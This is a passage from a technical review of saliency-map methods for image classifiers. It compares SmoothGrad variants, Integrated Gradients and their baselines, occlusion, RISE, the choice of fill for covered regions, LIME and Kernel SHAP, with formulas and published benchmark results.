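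Two noise levels can therefore rank the same pixels in opposite orders. If the score rises steadily with pixel A and oscillates rapidly with pixel B, B can look more important at low noise and A at high noise. Each map is correct for the function blurred at its noise level. People may try several levels and publish the map that matches their expectations. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose calculating the level from the network and the image, or averaging maps over a range of levels, which needs more backward passes. Showing maps at 5, 10 and 20% noise side by side is a simpler precaution.

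*WassersteinGrad*, a method for explaining weather forecasts, is designed for cases where the highlights in a saliency map move from one noisy copy of the input to another. Averaging the maps pixel by pixel blurs these highlights. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) criticises earlier theory for assuming that noise changes only the strength of the map at each location.

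Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. A white pixel is already at the maximum, so half of its noisy values exceed it. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, 12.6% of the pixel values fell outside the range, and every image was affected. The network still returns a score for such values, but it was not trained on them.

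AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level so that fewer samples fall outside the valid pixel range. At the recommended setting, the noise's standard deviation σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a dark pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise. For evenly spread pixel values, this cuts the share of samples outside the range from about 16% to 1.4%.

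AdaptGrad maps look cleaner than SmoothGrad maps and show more detail, even with only ten copies. It isn't clear that keeping the noise within the valid range is the reason. For evenly spread values, AdaptGrad's σ averages about 11% of the range, so a comparison with SmoothGrad at 20% noise changes the amount of noise as well as its placement. As AdaptGrad's inventors acknowledge, a nearly black pixel also gets very little noise even though it has plenty of room to become brighter, so more of the original fluctuation can remain there.

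### Squares, variances and noisy weights

Averaging signed slopes can hide a pixel's effect on the score. Suppose the score is f = 1 − x² and the pixel's value is x = 0, where the score is highest. Any change to the pixel lowers the score, but the slopes on the two sides have opposite signs, so SmoothGrad returns 0 at every noise level. A pixel whose brightness has to match its surroundings could behave like this.

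SmoothGrad-Squared avoids the cancellation by squaring each derivative before averaging, which gives 4σ² at the peak. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squares for this reason and report that they generally do better in pixel-removal tests. However, squaring preserves the ripple as well as the peak. In the ripple example, SmoothGrad-Squared settles at about 51 as the noise grows, and 50 of that comes from the ripple. This contradicts the formula in their paper, which implies that noise suppresses fast ripples in squared maps too. SmoothGrad suppresses ripples because their positive and negative slopes cancel, which can't happen once the slopes are squared.

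VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients at each pixel. SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad, because a variance is the average square minus the squared average. VarGrad is zero for any linear function, however steep, so it measures how much the slope changes, not how large it is. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, reports an analysis that reached this conclusion about VarGrad. The analysis also concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the blurred-function result.

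NoiseGrad leaves the image unchanged and multiplies the network's weights by random factors close to 1, then averages the gradients of the altered networks. FusionGrad alters both the weights and the image, so ten sets of weights and 50 noisy images require 500 backward passes. These maps describe an average over similar networks, which may be useful for studying what those networks have in common, but they describe the network that made the prediction less directly. Zhou and colleagues found that NoiseGrad added a lot of computation without making the maps much clearer.

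### Integrated Gradients

Noise around the image does little about saturation unless it is strong enough to reach a region where the score still changes. Integrated Gradients goes there deliberately. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual image x. For input value i, the result is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the value travels. In practice one takes m equally spaced steps and replaces the integral with a sum:

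IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i]

By the chain rule, the score changes with α at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of each slope times that input's distance. Adding up these changes from start to finish gives the total change in score, so the exact attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness provides a numerical check. With 20 to 300 steps, Sundararajan and colleagues usually got the sum of the attributions within 5% of the score difference, and they advise using more steps if the two don't match. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

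The saturating function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), illustrates the check. At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in score. If the slope at the kink is counted as 0, the sum is 0.8 with ten steps and 0.98 with 100.

Passing the check shows that the total is right, but each pixel's share can still be wrong because errors at different pixels can cancel. It also does not justify the straight line or the chosen baseline, since the attributions add up in the same way for any smooth path from any baseline.

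One application in the original paper is good evidence that the method can reveal something true about a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

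### What the baseline hides

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions sum to approximately the prediction. This advice suits probabilities better than logits, which have no natural zero. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. An attacker could give a picture of a microscope a score of zero for "elephant" by adding a specially designed pattern, and if that picture were the baseline, traces of the pattern could appear in the map.

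A black image seems to fit, but it brings back the problem of multiplying the gradient by the input: black pixels always get zero. Dark pixels shrink as well. If a mole has a brightness of 0.1 and the skin around it 0.8, the same average slope produces a value eight times larger on the skin. A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for a classifier that looks for dark moles. Every other baseline has a blind spot of its own:

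| Baseline | Where the map is weak or misleading |
|---|---|
| Black | Black and very dark areas |
| White | White and very bright areas |
| Average of the training images | Pixels close to the average |
| Blurred copy of the image | Smooth areas that blurring barely changes |
| Random noise | No fixed colour, but the noise leaves its own pattern in the map |
| Many training images, with the results averaged | No fixed colour, but the cost rises with the number of images |

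A blurred copy used as the baseline can also keep much of the original image's score, which leaves little difference in score to attribute to individual pixels. If the baseline is another photograph, the images along the path are blends of the two that look like neither.

The simplest safeguard is to compute the map once with a black baseline and once with a white one, and distrust any region that appears in only one map. Because of the preprocessing described earlier, a baseline of zeros may not be black, so this is worth checking too.

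The baseline also affects what the signs mean. Relative to a black baseline, a negative value means only that the pixel's brightness lowered the score. In a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative values inside the lesions and positive values around them, and took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. But the network might be using the darkness inside the lesion as evidence for the disease. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove more generally that the sign of an averaged gradient can depend on how far the averaging extends, so a negative value need not mean a negative contribution.

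### Noise picked up along the path

Averaging along a path also smooths out some fluctuation, but Integrated Gradients maps are often still speckled because pixels can accumulate attributions on stretches where the score barely changes. If one pixel contributes +0.3 on such a stretch and another contributes −0.3, the two cancel in the sum and the completeness check passes, but both pixels appear in the map.

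Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, followed 100 ImageNet images along paths of 200 steps. The score typically stayed flat at first, changed rapidly, then reached a plateau, and the spikes in the gradients were noisier on the two flat stretches. Their method keeps the same path but divides the change in the score at each step among the inputs, with weights proportional to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is the derivative for input i and τ controls how evenly the weights spread. The flat stretches add almost nothing to the attributions because the score barely changes there.

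When the researchers altered the image imperceptibly, the new maps changed about 47 times less on average than those of the next-best method. In tests that depend only on the ranking of the pixels, the average advantage was 0.44%. The method thus makes maps much steadier without noticeably improving the ranking. It also loses a useful guarantee of Integrated Gradients, which always gives zero credit to an input that the network ignores. Such an input has a derivative of zero, but exp(0) is 1, so the new method still gives it a share of the credit.

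Neither kind of averaging is always better. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested several methods on tiny images in which a known four-pixel shape determined the class. When the shape moved and rotated from image to image, Integrated Gradients located it far more accurately than SmoothGrad. But when the shape stayed in place and multiplied a random background, Integrated Gradients did worse than random guessing and SmoothGrad did clearly better.

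### Other paths

Instead of changing how credit is calculated along the path, a method can change the path itself. The path matters because the order in which inputs change affects how much credit each one gets. In the earlier example of f = x₁·x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input ½. If x₁ changes first, f stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. With two redundant inputs, as in f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the first to change gets all the credit instead, because it raises f to its maximum.

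Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes this history and gives four repaired sets of conditions, each of which Integrated Gradients alone satisfies within a defined class of methods. One set requires that attributions add up to the score difference, that they combine linearly when networks do, that unused inputs get zero, and that the method meets a condition on symmetric inputs. These results support using the straight line for a given baseline, but they don't help with choosing the baseline.

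Most later paths try to avoid noisy gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives first. Myana and colleagues object that this avoids informative gradients as well as noisy ones. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Several other methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. This model has to be trained separately, and the saliency map then depends on it too.

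Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, needs no second model. It brings in broad structure before fine detail:

1. Subtract the baseline from the image, separately for each colour channel.
2. Split each difference into a sum of simple patterns by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation that also gives each pattern a size. In photographs, the large patterns mostly carry broad shapes and the small ones texture and noise.
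3. Fade the patterns in along the path, the largest first.
4. At each step, multiply the gradient by the change in the image, and add up the results.

At the recommended setting, the largest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half that size fades in between 30% and 70%, and the smallest patterns only after 60%. If all the patterns fade in together over the whole path, the method becomes ordinary Integrated Gradients. The attributions still add up to the score difference.

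The maps look cleaner, and the method did best in most ImageNet benchmark comparisons. It took about 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a given number of patterns, the path recovers as much of the image difference as possible. They note that this result concerns images and does not guarantee that the map is faithful to the network. In a small trial on text, the method approached the accuracy of ordinary Integrated Gradients only when the patterns overlapped heavily.

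The attributions also depend on the order in which the path introduces features. If an animal's outline and its fur are each enough to identify it, they are redundant in the same way as x₁ and x₂. If the path introduces the outline first, the outline will tend to get the credit, even if the network would have recognised the animal from its fur alone. A clean map from such a path is therefore weak evidence that the network relies more on shape than on texture. A more direct test is to remove either the outline or the fur from the image and measure the score.

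## Covering parts of the image and measuring the change

Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time, while RISE covers many parts in random combinations, and both record how the score changes. Both methods must replace the covered pixels with something, called the fill, and the network may react to the fill as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

### Sliding a patch across the image

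Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion. They wanted to know whether a classifier recognises the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the intact image and note the score.
2. Cover a small square with grey and run the network again.
3. Record the drop in the score at that position.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.

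Zeiler and Fergus also made a second map, showing the network's most probable class at each position of the square. One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. They concluded that the network locates objects, although they published only three such examples.

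The patch size and stride determine the cost. For an image W pixels wide, a patch k pixels wide and a stride of s, there are (W − k)/s + 1 positions per side, rounded down, and the number of calls is the square of that. For a 224 by 224 image:

| Patch width | Stride | Positions | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 |
| 64 | 8 | 21 × 21 | 441 |
| 29 | 3 | 66 × 66 | 4,356 |
| 29 | 1 | 196 × 196 | 38,416 |

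*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-pixel patch with a stride of 8. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3, because a stride of 1 was too slow.

The stride sets the spacing of the map's values, but the patch size limits the detail they can show. With a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3, neighbouring positions share 90% of their area. If the network relied on a single pixel, every patch covering that pixel would lower the score equally, and the map would show a square about 29 pixels wide. A 66 by 66 map therefore looks more detailed than it is. A smaller patch gives a sharper map but may hide too little to affect the score.

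Agarwal and Nguyen made maps of 1,000 images using five patch sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels, and found that the maps of a single image varied with patch size. It makes sense to match the patch to the size of the feature being tested, such as the ruler in a skin-cancer photograph, and to check the result with a second size.

A regular scan also uses most of its calls on areas that don't matter. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) proposes using the results so far to choose where to put the next patch.

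### Why one patch at a time is not enough

Occlusion misses redundant evidence, as the example of the two headlights showed. It makes the opposite error when the network needs two parts together. Covering either part removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it.

Images can contain a lot of redundant information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed 75 of the 196 patches from images given to a vision transformer. In their examples, the model either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one for the patches that remained. Removing a single patch from such an image would probably change the model's output very little.

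A larger patch solves the problem only if it covers all the redundant parts at once. Testing every pair of patches on a 14 by 14 grid takes 19,110 model calls, and testing every group of three takes more than 1.2 million. Testing random combinations shows what happens when several parts are missing and takes fewer calls.

### RISE: covering random combinations

RISE defines a pixel's importance as the average score over all the masked images in which that pixel stays visible. It estimates this average from a random sample of masks. For a 224 by 224 image, Petsiuk and colleagues make and use each mask as follows:

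1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Each cell becomes about 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network and record the score.

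They started from a coarse grid because removing individual pixels at random can make the score jump erratically, and because there are 2 to the power of 50,176 ways to do it. The grid reduces this to 2 to the power of 49 combinations, or about 560 trillion, which is still far too many to try but is easier to sample.

With N masks, the map is

S(pixel) ≈ [f(m₁⊗x)·m₁(pixel) + … + f(m_N⊗x)·m_N(pixel)] / (N × average mask value)

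Each mask contributes to the map in proportion to the score it produced. The average mask value is ½ here, so the divisor is the number of masks expected to keep the pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the in-between values created by enlarging the masks, a pixel's value in the map is the mean prediction over the masks that keep it.

In the earlier example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃ at (1, 1, 0.4), the average score is 1.1 when x₁ is kept, 1.1 when x₂ is kept and 0.95 when x₃ is kept. RISE therefore ranks the two redundant features highest, while occlusion gives them zero. RISE detects them because some of its masks remove one of the two, and the score then depends on the other.

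A feature that the network ignores would get 0.85 in this example, the average score over all masks. Unimportant features in a RISE map therefore have values close to the average score, not close to zero. Subtracting the average makes the map easier to read, because the ignored feature then gets 0 and the other three get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10.

### How well RISE works

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Their main comparison scored each map by removing pixels in order of importance (deletion, where lower is better) and by restoring them to a blurred image (insertion, where higher is better). These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

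| Method | Calls per image | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best, but it used 18 times as many calls to the model as occlusion and eight times as many as LIME, so the comparison doesn't show that its masks are better for the same amount of computation. On VGG16 the deletion scores of RISE and LIME were close, at 0.098 and 0.101, and the standard deviation of the RISE score over three runs was 0.0025.

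Petsiuk and colleagues also checked how often a map's brightest point fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On PASCAL VOC with VGG16, RISE succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best method that used the network's internals. With ResNet-50, RISE reached 88.9%, slightly below CAM's 90.6%.

More recent results are less favourable to RISE. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion beat RISE on a similar test for seven of the eight networks. On ResNet-50, occlusion scored 95% and RISE 82%, while a random point would have scored about 61%. RISE was faster, taking 0.67 seconds per image compared with 11 seconds for occlusion, but its maps were very diffuse.

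*RISE* uses such a map to examine a mistake by ResNet-50, which detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The method works for any model that returns a number, and they also applied it to the probability of single words in an image caption.

### The sampling noise that remains

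Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some RISE maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size, and that highlights can remain on the background. They attribute this partly to sampling only some of the possible masks. The small standard deviations they report are for averages over a whole set of images, so they don't rule out sampling noise in a single map.

Part of the noise comes from dividing each pixel's total score by the expected number of masks that keep it. Suppose a network returns 0.8 for every masked image, so the correct map is flat. With 4,000 masks, about 2,000 should keep any given pixel. If 2,050 keep it, the pixel gets 0.8 × 2,050 / 2,000 = 0.82 and looks slightly important. Dividing by the sum of the pixel's actual mask values instead gives exactly 0.8.

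The rest of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, as it does with the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. Comparing two maps made with different random masks is the easiest way to see how much remains. Nishankar and colleagues found RISE maps very stable when they changed the image slightly, but they used a single random seed, so this result is weak evidence about the noise from sampling.

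### The unfamiliar-image objection

The main objection to all these methods is that a covered image is unlike anything the network saw in training. The score may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed. The measured drop is real, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the covered part.

In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the right class for a photograph of a freight car. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, this would mean that the background mattered far more than the car.

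Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence that this is a general problem. They blacked out 16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50. The predictions drifted towards "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", which fit the pattern of black squares better than they fit the photographs. This happened whether they removed the most salient patches first, the least salient first or patches at random. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had little to do with its content. Agarwal and Nguyen found a similar drift with LIME, where about 20% of the greyed images it produced were classified as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom.

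The objection is more serious for RISE than for occlusion. A 29 by 29 pixel patch covers 1.7% of a 224 by 224 image, while RISE removes half of the image on average. RISE's masks have smooth edges, which may help, but the shape of the visible region can still mislead a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon.

Covering a single patch can also give misleading results. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel grey patch over 1,000 images and looked only at positions outside the box around the object. The probability changed by 0.09 on average. When a generative model filled the same squares with plausible content, the change was 0.04. Plain occlusion therefore tends to make the area around the object appear important.

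Zeiler and Fergus's second map shows which class the network predicts for each position of the covering patch, which gives a simple check on the effect of the fill. If the dog's face is hidden and a ball is in view, "tennis ball" is a sensible prediction. If the network predicts "jigsaw puzzle", it is probably responding to the fill.

### Constant colour, noise, blur or generated content

Much of the work on this objection looks for a better fill.

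A constant colour is simple and easy to reproduce, but no colour is neutral. Jain and colleagues saw much the same drift with the dataset's average colour and with random colours as with black. When they ran LIME with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions for ResNet-50 agreed between colours hardly more than random regions would. Giving each superpixel its own average colour does not solve this. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), it hides less information than a single colour does, especially when the superpixels are small, because the filled image still resembles the photograph.

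Filling the patch with noise removes the original texture but adds a new one. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version of occlusion that used a patch of random pixels. A less disruptive variant draws each pixel from the image's own distribution of intensities. *IBO* (2024), which deals with microscope images of tissue, considers this more realistic than a black or blurred patch but warns that it can still create artefacts.

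Blur looks less strange because it adds no sharp edges, and Jain and colleagues found less drift with it. But it leaves coarse evidence in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The problem is worse for small patches, since a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for the lost detail.

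Generated content comes from a model trained to fill holes in photographs, known as an inpainter. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue for this approach. Instead of asking how the classifier reacts to a grey hole, they ask what it would answer on average if the hidden region contained something plausible:

score without region r = average of f(visible pixels, generated r)

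where the average is over fills that the generator considers likely, given the visible pixels.

Two studies compared ways of filling the removed parts of an image. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in four ways and counted how often Inception v3 still named the right class. It classified 92.3% of the intact images correctly. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest region that keeps a ResNet's score high, repeating the search with different fills for the rest of the image. They tested the resulting maps on 50,000 images using localisation error and a crop score. Localisation error is how often a box around the highlighted region fails to match the box people had drawn. The crop score is lower, and so better, when a small crop around the region is enough for the classifier to recognise the class.

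| Fill | Correct with the bird filled in | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 13.3% | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Generated | 8.9% | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The low figure for noise does not show that noise is the best fill, because accuracy falls both when a fill removes the evidence and when it confuses the network. In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, which should leave the object recognisable. The probability of the correct class stayed higher with generated fills than with grey, noise or blur. Generated fills therefore lower the score when the object is removed but largely preserve it when only scattered pixels are, which is good evidence that they disturb the network less.

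In Chang and colleagues' other two tests, generated fills had the best crop score but the worst localisation error. They explain that maps made with these fills mark small, informative areas, sometimes outside the object, such as the net around a fish. They don't expect such maps to match boxes drawn around whole objects.

A much simpler fill, which replaces each hidden pixel with the average of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window, also did well. Its localisation error was 46.7% and its crop score was 0.543, both better than the results for grey, noise and blur. It is worth trying where no suitable generator exists.

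### What a generator adds

A generator can put back what the patch was meant to remove. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car. Suppose that when a dog's ear is covered, the generator draws another ear 70% of the time, with a score of 0.9, and plain fur 30% of the time, with a score of 0.5. If the original score was 0.9, the average drops to 0.78 and the ear appears to contribute only 0.12, although replacing it with fur lowers the score by 0.4. The 0.12 correctly measures how much the ear adds to what the rest of the picture already implies, but it understates how strongly the network responds to ears.

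Generators also introduce errors. The inpainter replaced birds with believable background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and replaced the background instead, the new background contained feathers and beaks. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only be as good as its generator. A generator trained on everyday photographs may work poorly on medical scans.

Inpainting the covered patches instead of filling them with grey improved ordinary occlusion modestly. Agarwal and Nguyen's localisation error fell from 41.9% to 39.0%, about the same as the error from drawing a box around the whole image. Their inpainter took 0.2 seconds for a 512 by 512 image, so a map with 4,356 positions would need almost 15 minutes for the fills alone.

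### Removing patches without a fill

Vision transformers offer a way to avoid the fill. A transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches. The model's answers no longer drifted towards puzzles and mazes, and when they did change, they usually stayed related to the original answer.

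This is the most convincing reply to the objection, but the method doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete image. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which an online service won't provide, and it can only remove whole patches.

One can retrain a convolutional network on images with missing patches so that such images are no longer outside its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, and its answers then changed much less when they removed patches. As with training on noisy images, however, the map then explains the retrained network rather than the original. Retraining made little difference to the transformer, which suggests that it already handled missing tokens well.

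Another option is to keep the fill but give less weight to masked images that look abnormal. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports that this weighting improved the deletion score of RISE by about 14% on ResNet-50 and 7% on VGG16. The weights depend on a judgement of what looks normal, so this method also relies on an assumption from outside the network.

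### When to use these methods

Covering parts of the image and measuring the change is a natural choice when a model returns only its outputs or when the question is about a few known regions. Five regions, such as a mole, a ruler and three areas of skin, give only 32 combinations of covered and uncovered, so one can test them all and find redundant pairs directly. The number of combinations doubles with each added region, reaching 1,024 for ten.

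The results are also easy to explain to someone outside the field. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the claim that "covering the ruler with skin colour lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 0.9 to 0.3". The claim should include the fill used, and it is more trustworthy if a second fill gives a similar result and covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the skin does not.

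These methods are a poor choice for fine detail because the size of the patch or grid cell limits their resolution. When gradients are available, optimising the mask directly can find an effective combination of regions with fewer wasted calls to the network, although the resulting mask's effect may depend on quirks of the network.

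## Fitting a simple model around one image

LIME removes random combinations of regions from an image, as RISE does, and then fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The weights of that model become the saliency map.

The plain gradient also gives a linear model. By the first-order Taylor approximation,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

so very close to the image x, the score behaves like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. Removing a dog's ear is a much larger change, and the approximation may fail long before that. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, followed Inception v3's prediction along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with its details painted over. The prediction varied along the line in a way that the slope at either end did not capture. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes larger changes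 and looks for the linear model that best matches the scores they produce.

### How LIME works on an image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define an explanation as the simple model that minimises the sum of two terms. One is its error on altered copies of the input, with more weight on copies close to the original, and the other is a penalty for complexity. The simple model could be a decision tree, but they use linear ones. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the software's default procedure for images:

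1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position and gave about 60 superpixels per photograph in their tests.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, keep or remove every superpixel with equal probability, and fill the removed ones with their own average colour.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
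4. Give each copy i a weight π_i that is larger the more superpixels it keeps.
5. Describe each copy by a list z_i of ones (kept) and zeros (removed), and choose the intercept b and the weights w that minimise the sum of π_i × (f(x_i) − b − w·z_i)² over all copies, plus a small penalty on large weights.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five.

The 2016 version differed slightly, turning removed superpixels grey and using lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, to select ten superpixels before fitting the final weights. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, measured 4.4 seconds on a modern graphics processor.

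Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that superpixels can't represent every reason for a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. A linear model may also fit badly, so they suggest reporting how closely it matches the network on the altered copies.

### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad classifier. They trained one on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

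Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two misclassified images showed a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
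| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can reveal a large, easily recognised cue. The size of the effect is less certain, because no control group looked a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway.

### What the weights measure

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. If all copies count equally, the limit is simple:

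weight of superpixel j = 2 × (average score when j is kept − average score over all copies)

This is twice the difference between the RISE value and the average score. For the three-feature example, it gives the weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 in the earlier table.

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the weights for two very simple models. The first returns 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel and the fill is black, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). They describe this as dividing the importance evenly, but the total also shrinks. With five superpixels, each gets about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16. An object that the segmentation cuts into many pieces can therefore look less important than one left whole. A superpixel that contains a single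 pixel of the shape also gets as much weight as one that contains most of it.

The second model is linear, with a fixed weight λ for each pixel. LIME gives each superpixel a weight equal to the sum of λ × (pixel value − fill value) over its pixels. The default fill is the superpixel's average colour, so the differences between the pixel values and the fill add up to zero. If the model gives all of those pixels the same λ, the superpixel therefore gets a weight of zero, however large λ is.

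The formula for the linear model also matches Integrated Gradients, summed over each superpixel, with the filled image as the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels from the two methods using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, but only 0.35 for Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, where about half of each list matched. Random lists would score about 0.05. Integrated Gradients needed only 20 gradient computations per image, so it is a quick rough check when gradients are available.

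### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of linear fit but chooses the weights of the masks so that the coefficients equal SHAP values. With d regions, a mask that keeps s of them gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out this regression. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty image, so the linear model must match both scores exactly. In the three-feature example, the fitted model must predict 1.2 for the full input, where the equally weighted fit predicted 1.45. The formula also gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all regions. With 50 regions, the masks that keep exactly one have a combined weight of 1, while those that keep 25 have a combined weight of 0.08. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* points out that this is very different from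 the weighting that LIME's inventors chose by intuition.

### Choosing the regions

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of regions affects LIME's explanations of a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared regions from two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the printed text and regular grids, and repeated each explanation with different random masks. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between repeated runs, and R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model explains. Insertion and deletion are the tests used for RISE. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

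| Regions | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

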